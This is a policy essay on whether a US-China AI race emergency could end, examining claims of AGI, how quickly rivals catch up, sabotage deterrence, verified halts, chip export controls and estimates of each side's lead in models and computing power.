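Johnson's main difficulty was that al-Qaeda could not surrender. China's government can sign an agreement and order its laboratories to comply, whether or not it would want to. People also can't become part of China by pledging allegiance online, as they could with al-Qaeda. Training the most capable AI systems takes many specialized chips and much electricity, which are easier to measure than the number of militants in remote mountains. On these points, an AI race should be easier to end than the war on terror.

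The comparison with Iraq is too hopeful, though. The threat from Saddam's government clearly ended when that government fell, but no sensible policy for an AI race can depend on China's government disappearing. A termination condition would have to be based on what China does or can do, which brings back Johnson's problem of deciding how much capability is too much.

Other reasons the war on terror had no clear end apply almost unchanged to an AI race. The White House's aim of maintaining unchallenged dominance in AI, like the aim of preventing every future attack, can never be completed. A quiet period is also as ambiguous as it was in the war on terror. If China makes no sudden breakthrough, officials can say that racing kept the United States ahead, and critics can say that China was never racing. Officials also have much more to fear from ending an emergency too early than from ending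 it too late. A president who lifted the 2001 emergency a month before an attack would be blamed long afterward, while signing another renewal draws little press coverage.

The list of rivals could grow too. A government might begin by racing China, then count companies elsewhere that depend on Chinese chips or models as part of the Chinese effort, and then add any country that is catching up. If advanced AI also became cheap enough for small groups to build, a race that began against one state would have scattered opponents like those that made the war on terror so hard to end.

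Voters of both parties grew tired of the war on terror, which created pressure to end it that an AI race may lack. Obama said in 2013 that the wars since 2001 had cost well over a trillion dollars and that nearly 7,000 Americans had died in them. An AI race is also expensive, but it produces things people want to buy.

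## Would reaching AGI first end the emergency?

People who talk about an AI race often assume that it ends when one country wins by building AGI first. If they are right, the emergency has a simple termination condition, which the war on terror lacked.

### The case for a finish line

The best argument for this view is that AI can do AI research. A country that is slightly ahead when its systems become good enough at this research could use them to build better systems, use those to build even better ones, and soon be too far ahead to catch. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call the result an intelligence explosion if it runs fast enough.

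In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years better, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it.

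Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more cautious. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, he wrote that it was unclear how long the United States and its allies could remain the only countries with the most powerful AI. But because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, he thought a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "runaway advantage" and wanted to make sure that no authoritarian country was the first to reach this loop of AI helping to make smarter AI.

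If a runaway advantage is possible, the race could end. A rival that can never catch up is no longer competing, and people in the leading country would have no reason to fear that rival dominating them.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to think AGI would calm things down. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the main danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She thinks AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. On this argument, the arrival of AGI would reduce the danger no matter who built it.

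### After AGI, the dangerous months

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei thinks the danger ends when someone builds AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks the worst part begins at roughly that point. The leader still has to get from AGI to superintelligence and then turn it into military power, and until it does, its rivals have a strong incentive to attack its computing centers. The leader may also need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. China could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and start its own intelligence explosion. If it took fewer precautions, it could reach superintelligence first. On this account, a government that reached AGI first would have a stronger case for claiming an emergency than it had before.

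Amodei argued in his 2025 essay that the outcome depends on chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get them, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might even take the lead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. In that scenario, it would hardly matter who was first. Anthropic, his company, predicts in *2028* (2026) that an advantage in computing power will compound into a durable lead, but objects that the word "race" gives "the false impression that there is a finish line".

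Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to a decisive victory. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and sabotage its missiles with swarms of tiny drones, and Amodei is not confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects deterrence to survive because nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network.

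If Fearon is right, the stakes of the race are lower for both sides. A lead in AGI would not make it safe for the United States to invade China, or vice versa. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might attack first, even if it was wrong.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026 OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, 2026).

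Others disagreed at once. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra couldn't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). In October Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still put AGI two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives his estimate as 2028 or 2029.

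Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company has also described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the first definition depends on what societies choose to pay for. She asked which humans the second refers to, and what the AI would be smarter at. A system that did most office work could meet the charter's definition and still do worse than Walsh's eight-year-old.

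There is also no agreed test for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition or threshold. It lists many tests researchers have proposed, including Alan Turing's imitation game and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of AGI.

Brockman pointed to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without telling it the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The foundation that runs the benchmark called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

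A government could therefore quote Huang to justify ending the emergency, or Walsh or Hassabis to justify continuing it. If officials had accepted Huang's claim, they would have concluded that an American company won the race in September 2026. But that same month Trump was still saying that regulation could wait because "whoever wins AI wins".

The dispute also weakens Kreps's hope that AGI would end a period of dangerous ambiguity, since its arrival can't reassure anyone who doesn't believe it has happened. Secrecy makes this worse. AGI Society notes that, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI said the proposed proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. The first AGI could similarly run inside a company for some time before a rival government, or even the company's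 own government, found out.

### The clause that OpenAI and Microsoft dropped

AGI has served as a termination condition in at least one contract. OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest early investor, exclusive rights to some of its technology until OpenAI reached AGI. The programmer Simon Willison has collected the clause's successive versions. In late 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified it or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

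This was a much better condition than any government has written for the AI race. It specified who would make the declaration and who would check it, and part of it set a date for the rights to end even if the experts never agreed.

The companies nevertheless gave it up in April 2026, a little over four months before Brockman announced the AGI era. OpenAI now owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a nonexclusive license through 2032, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business. The companies may have had purely commercial reasons, because OpenAI was also making a large deal with Amazon. Still, with a great deal of money at stake, they replaced a working definition of AGI and a panel to apply it with calendar dates.

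### How quickly rivals catch up

Even if everyone agreed that an American company had built AGI, its lead might be short. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI is "leaky", so a country that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities.

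Companies can also copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson would also expect espionage in a true race, and they consider AI models in private data centers easier to steal than nuclear secrets.

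Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. They explain that these leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how, whereas advances in AI spread through published papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

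Lithography is an exception, though, because it makes the chips AI runs on. A Chinese company may be able to copy a training method in four months and still lack the chips to use it on the same scale. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 shifted the contest from chips toward algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Amodei instead expected fewer companies to keep up once training budgets rose to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when companies were just starting to spend on this kind of training and an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

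So far the evidence modestly favors Arbel and Tokson. In May 2026, sixteen months after R1, Anthropic still claimed only that American systems were "at least several months" ahead. It argues that Chinese companies stayed close by smuggling chips, renting banned ones in foreign data centers and distilling American models, and that the gap would grow if the United States stopped these practices. That may be true, since by one analysis Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But smuggling and distillation are also ways that technology spreads, and a government that has failed to stop them for years can't assume it will succeed as soon as AGI arrives.

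### Two countries seven months apart

The dispute about recursive self-improvement is partly about how to measure a lead. Suppose two countries follow the same path of AI progress, but one is seven months behind. That gap is realistic, since Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's latest base model was close to American models seven to ten months older. Let "capability" be something that can double, such as the amount of research a country's AI can do in a month, and let D be the number of months it takes to double.

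The second country reaches each level of capability seven months after the first, however fast progress becomes, but faster progress widens the gap in capability between them. If capability doubles every D months, the leader's capability at any moment is 2^(7/D) times its rival's. That is about 3.4 times if capability doubles every four months, and 128 times if it doubles every month.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can take this illustration as support, because the leader becomes vastly more capable than its rival even though its lead stays at seven months. The illustration also weakens the argument from diffusion, because evidence that rivals catch up in a few months doesn't show that a few months are harmless. If capability doubled every month, even a four-month delay, like the one between o1 and R1, would leave the leader 16 times as capable as its rival. Arbel and Tokson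 write that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, but in the illustration competitors start seven months late and stay that far behind.

But the illustration doesn't give the leader a permanent victory either, because its rival reaches the same capability seven months later. If progress then slows to one doubling every 14 months, the leader's advantage falls from 128 times to about 1.4. The leader would have to use its advantage before it shrank, and Arbel and Tokson argue that only permanently disabling the rival would preserve it. Having 128 times the research capacity also need not mean having 128 times the military power. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks, and even Aschenbrenner concedes that China is better at building power plants.

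For a runaway advantage, the two countries would have to be on different growth paths. If the leader's capability doubled every month and its rival's every two months, the ratio between them would double every two months. A shortage of chips could slow the rival in this way, for example. But then the leader's lasting superiority would come from its chips, and reaching AGI first would not be enough.

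### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The value of a seven-month lead depends on D, so it matters whether AI is already speeding up AI progress. Progress seems to have sped up. In a 2020 paper, Amodei's team suggested that better algorithms made a training budget go about 1.68 times as far each year, and in January 2025 Amodei guessed that the figure had risen to about 4. If capability grew at the same rate as those gains, D would have fallen from about 16 months to six, and a developer with a seven-month lead would have gone from being 1.4 times as capable as its rival to 2.2 times. Both annual estimates exclude growth in training spending, and Amodei did not say that AI had caused the speedup.

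AI has begun to do some of the work of developing AI. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing all or almost all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic. That May, Anthropic wrote that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models.

But a company whose AI writes most of its code may not be advancing any faster. Each new advance may be harder to find than the last, in which case the company needs the AI just to keep up its old pace.

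Suppose that capability doubles every four months when people do all the research. If AI then did half of it instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast and capability would double every two months. A seven-month lead would then make the leader about 11 times as capable as its rival. For the same lead to make it 128 times as capable, AI would have to do three-quarters of the research instantly. The real effect would probably be smaller in both cases because, as Anthropic points out, finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power for experiments.

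A company could therefore announce that it had built AGI without having entered the kind of explosion that would make its lead decisive.

### What reaching AGI would end

Even so, once an American company has built AGI, the need to build it first can no longer excuse skipping safety tests.

Officials would probably reply that other races remain. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five between the United States and China: to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply the rest of the world with it, and a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest. They also quote David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, who thought winning meant that 80% of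 the world used American technology, which no company would achieve just by building AGI.

These may be good reasons to invest in AI, but they are different from the fear that a rival will be the only one with AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen asks people who want to win the race, "then what?" That question would be especially awkward for officials who wanted to keep the same exemptions for a new purpose. The need to get AI into American factories, for example, would hardly justify skipping safety tests on a model that already existed.

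## Would neutralizing a rival end the emergency?

A country that builds AGI first but expects its rival to catch up within months may decide it must stop the rival. It could conquer the rival or force it to submit, sabotage its AI projects, deny it chips and other inputs, or get it to stop verifiably. These options range from war to a treaty, and people who talk about beating China rarely say which they mean.

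### Conquest or submission

Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win a military AI race is to permanently disable the competitor. A country could conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to ever do AI research again, or threaten annihilation so credibly that the competitor accepts permanent subordination.

They call the unprovoked use of a superweapon against a peaceful competitor a "moral abomination" that would shatter alliances and probably provoke escalation, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They also argue that policymakers who mean a war of domination when they speak of winning should say so and let the public debate it.

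Conquest would at least be easy to recognize. When the Allies occupied Germany in 1945, they seized its uranium and detained its leading nuclear scientists, so they knew the German atomic program was over. Destroying a rival's laboratories without occupying the country would be a much less certain success. Arbel and Tokson point out that it would require continual monitoring, since the rival could rebuild. A country that instead threatened its rival with annihilation would have to keep the threat credible for as long as it wanted the rival to obey.

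Conquest is also an odd remedy for people who justified racing by the fear of foreign domination, because they would be imposing that domination on the Chinese. On Walzer's account, they would have to show that no other means would work.

Arbel and Tokson's claim is about winning, though, so it leaves room for a race that ends without a winner.

### A defeated rival with nuclear weapons

China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and it would still have them after losing an AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China today but is unwilling to risk losing a major city to do it. Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear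 systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could disrupt.

Some writers think AGI would make this kind of deterrence irrelevant. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a country can safely wait in a nuclear standoff because its enemy fears retaliation, but that waiting is fatal in an AGI race because the loser has no credible second strike. A commentary from the Lowy Institute similarly concludes that each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other does. But this result depends on the premise that the winner dominates the loser in every domain. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep the second-strike capability it has now.

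An AI victory would not be a safe way to end the emergency under either view. If AI cannot disarm China, the United States would still face a humiliated nuclear rival. If AI can disarm China, China may attack first. Katzke and Futerman think it might strike data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that is losing ground might also let machines decide when to launch its missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

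It seems the AI emergency could end while the danger from Chinese nuclear weapons continued, provided China did not think it was about to lose its deterrent. The United States lived with those weapons long before anyone worried about an AI race. But an attempt to neutralize China by force would make China think it was about to lose its deterrent.

### Sabotage and the threat of it

Sabotage has the narrower aim of stopping a project while leaving the country alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning up to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

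In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to regard a rival's possession of vastly more capable AI as a "severe national security emergency" and to sabotage any project that might lead to it. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They also want states to make the arrangement safer by discussing what would provoke an attack and by building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

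Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a more specific trigger for threatening sabotage: an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They consider "AGI" too empty a threshold to base a threat on. They argue that sabotage is feasible because the data centers for frontier AI cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

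If MAIM worked, it would end the case for haste. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, so a government that accepted it could no longer excuse skipping safety tests by saying that it had to reach superintelligence first. Trying to get there first would make its own project a target.

But other exceptional measures would continue. Each government would have to keep spying on the other's laboratories and stay ready to attack them, and its only sign of success would be that nothing had happened yet. This is close to the permanent emergency that Walzer saw in nuclear deterrence, although it is morally better in one respect, since it threatens computers rather than civilians.

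Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years" until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. On their account, then, sabotage gives states time to end the emergency some other way. They have not said how states would know when to make that move.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's "ongoing" preemption of Iran's nuclear program, a case that shows how long sabotage can go on. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and American bombers struck Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Fifteen years of intermittent attacks had delayed the program without ending it, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going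 to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Sabotage would probably also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it could slow AI progress but not halt it permanently, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and chips without a giant data center. Eventually a developer might be able to pass today's frontier without such a data center, and a saboteur would then have no obvious target. Developers may also learn to protect their systems from hackers, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat.

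It is also hard to know what a rival is doing. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new algorithm that mattered far more than the chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company was not hiding, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

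Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer about deterrence, since a rival that is unsure where the line is may stay well back from it. But it doesn't help with termination, because a government has to know which side of the line its rival is on to decide whether to give up emergency measures.

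### Denial of chips and other inputs

A government can also try to deny a rival the inputs its AI projects need. In CFR's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire explains that American officials chose to restrict chips because they expected computing power to be extremely important for AI and because the United States dominated the technology.

Chips are easier to count than ideas, but it is not clear what count would amount to success. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. China would remain a rival even if those efforts worked. To show that denying it chips had neutralized it, officials would have to name a level of AI that China could not reach, estimate the computing power it would require, and add up China's imported, smuggled, rented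 and domestically made chips. They would have to repeat the exercise whenever better algorithms reduced the requirement. They would also have to maintain the controls until China gave up or learned to make the chips itself, and the controls give it a strong reason to learn.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a belief in Washington that the only rational strategy is to combine maximum denial with maximum acceleration, and questions whether that belief rests on a full understanding of the competition. If officials expected denial to take China out of the race, they would not need to accelerate as well.

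### A verified decision to stop

In *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition* (2025), Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that the United States must keep China from ever reaching certain levels of AI and be able to confirm that China has stopped trying. He thinks that merely being first cannot accomplish either.

His case for containment is that some capabilities are dangerous even in the hands of the side that is behind. Suppose China had an AI system that could disrupt the command and control of American nuclear weapons a small percentage of the time. An American system that could do the same to China more reliably would be little comfort. China has the same reason to fear American AI, so each country has an interest in containing the other.

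Confirmation matters because a rival that seems to have given up might still be working in secret. It could eventually overtake the leader, or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up. Adler calls giving up in a way others can confirm "verifiably yielding", and warns that methods for confirming that a country is not building AGI are "very understudied".

Iraq shows why a rival's decision to stop is not enough to end an emergency. Saddam Hussein's government had abandoned its nuclear weapons program in the 1990s, but it had not yielded verifiably, in Adler's terms. American officials did not believe the program had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003.

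South Africa is the encouraging example. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and then admitted to the program and let international inspectors examine its records and facilities. Other countries could then say that the program was over and roughly when it had ended, without having to defeat South Africa or keep threatening it.

A similar halt in AI would be the best ending neutralization could bring. The rival would no longer be racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised model shows a gain from racing only if the rival is racing too. Both countries would keep their nuclear deterrents, so neither would have a new reason to strike first. The emergency would end with a public event, such as a joint declaration followed by an inspectors' report, that citizens could cite when they asked for normal rules to return.

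Inspections would have to continue for as long as anyone could restart, but that would not make the emergency permanent. International inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants for decades under ordinary treaties, and hardly anyone considers their visits a crisis measure.

Katzke and Futerman believe AI is well suited to this. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. That expectation was more plausible in December 2024 than it is now. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for AI that does AI research. These companies also sell chatbots and coding tools, so the forbidden project might look very much like their next commercial product.

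Research on verification has grown since Adler wrote in May 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the computing a country declares is really what it says it is, and they have to check that it is not hiding any more. The study covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it proposes six largely independent ways to check on them:

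- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in a system for detecting cheating. Governments could begin using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work against a determined cheat. Until researchers make substantial progress on the technical methods, cheats could probably get around them.

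Some of the groundwork for verification could be done quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to two years to separate AI data centers from other computing, so that a center's power use would reveal more about what it was doing. It gives the same estimate for keeping AI data centers off sensitive military sites, where a host government would be reluctant to admit inspectors. Still, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) recommends speeding up the development of verification technology, so a government that wanted to confirm a halt today would have to rely mostly on people.

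The political obstacles may be greater. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that binding, enforceable agreements between the United States and China are "probably not possible right now". LawAI calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because countries would miss out on cures, inventions and immense wealth. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that would let people keep using current AI that is safe, but people would still miss out on the benefits of better systems. Adler himself thinks China might yield only if the United States had a dominant lead, which it may never get.

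That last worry applies mainly if China stops and the United States does not. If both stop, neither has to surrender. Katzke and Futerman argue that states that understood the dangers would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. It is uncertain whether Chinese and American leaders have these preferences, but a government can't claim that its rival refused a mutual halt if it has never offered one.

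### The next rival

Even if China stopped, other countries would still know that powerful AI was possible, and over time they would need fewer chips to build it. If algorithms keep improving at the fourfold annual rate that Amodei guessed, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 of the same chips in three years and about 100 in five. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects with thousands of chips. A verified halt by China could therefore hold and still leave a growing number of countries, and eventually companies, able to do what China had agreed not to do.

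Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, which should slow algorithmic progress. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also holds that no country, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to create superintelligence, and it contemplates "protective actions" against a member that withdraws. Even if the agreement let two great powers stop threatening each other, they might then have to threaten every other country to enforce it.

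This may be unavoidable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. But it would be a mistake to treat every later competitor as a continuation of the emergency with China. Arbel and Tokson recall that nuclear weapons technology eventually reached Pakistan and North Korea. Those were serious problems, but the race with Nazi Germany had still ended. A government that declared an emergency over China should have to end it once China verifiably stopped. If it then wanted exceptional powers against another country, it should have to show that this country had the chips, researchers and intention to become a comparable threat.

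## Would a secure lead end the emergency?

A government that cannot count on winning the race or stopping its rival could settle for keeping a lead big enough for its purpose. This is the least drastic of the candidate endings, since the rival can carry on with its research.

### A threshold or a maximum

A lead can work as a termination condition only if it has a threshold, such as six months. A government can reach a six-month lead, and other people can check whether it has. A government that aims for the largest lead it can get will never finish, because it could always be further ahead.

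In September 2022, the United States dropped its threshold for a sufficient lead in advanced chips. In a speech that month, President Biden's national security adviser explained that export controls had followed a "sliding scale", on which the country needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

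Sullivan was talking about chips rather than AI models, and he was not claiming an emergency. Much of the speech was about research funding, visas for scientists and work with allies. "As large as possible" is a reasonable direction for ordinary policy, just as a country can always want lower infant mortality. It causes trouble only if someone suspends a rule until the country has a lead that large, because the rule would then never return. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail over China, Washington "needs a clear definition of success".

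The Trump administration's main goals have no threshold either. The 2025 Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance without specifying how large a lead that requires, and in September 2026 Trump treated America's lead as a reason to keep racing. David Sacks's market-share test is an exception because it is measurable. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that the United States loses if 80% of the world uses Chinese technology, which leaves open what happens if neither country reaches 80%. But market share has little to do with the fear of foreign domination, because American companies could supply most of the world's AI while China kept one extremely dangerous system for itself.

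### How far ahead are American models?

Even an official who wanted a threshold would have to decide what to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch scores each model on an index that combines its results on different tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and measures the time since the best American score was last no higher than that. It treats scores within one point as equal.

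With this method, the gap depends heavily on release dates. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. The 14-month figure comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The method also compares only released models, so it misses any stronger system that a company is keeping to itself.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, runs from about 141 to 147. According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so that six-point range equals about five months of progress. Some of this error should cancel out because Epoch scores both countries' models in the same way, but the figures are still too imprecise to distinguish a six-month lead from a seven-month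 one.

The choice between points and months matters as well. In December 2025 the best American model scored about 154 and the best Chinese one about 145, a gap of nine points. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of eight points, or four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

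The lead in points had hardly changed, but the lead in months was much shorter than the earlier average, apparently because progress had sped up. A government that required a six-month lead would have concluded that its lead was no longer secure, while one that required an eight-point lead would have seen little change. As in the example of two countries seven months apart, a one-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

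Other estimates vary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put the American lead at six to nine months. The size of the lead also depends on which tests one counts. The Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 19 of these on which Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Someone who saw only the OpenAI comparison might have thought China had caught up.

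### How far ahead is American computing power?

America's lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They could not see the chips, so they worked from satellite images of the roofs. They used the size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. Moving fans and water vapor suggested which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming that Huawei installed them four months after selling them. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Huawei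 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The whole site therefore has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 12% of its capacity.

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached that size in August 2026. By this measure, China was two years behind, not seven months. The capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, whereas Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by only about three-quarters by early 2028. If both trends continue, Horinger will by then have about 3% of the largest data center's capacity.

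A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of how the two countries compare, because China could have many more data centers of moderate size. Estimates of the national totals show a smaller but still large American advantage. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The 2024 shares of advanced chips in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* imply five to one.

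China's total AI computing power is hard to estimate because some of the chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the high figure is right, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of the total. One, based on chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud services, came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, based on how much computing Chinese users seem to need, came to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second estimator already knew the first estimate and admits that his method involved much more guessing.

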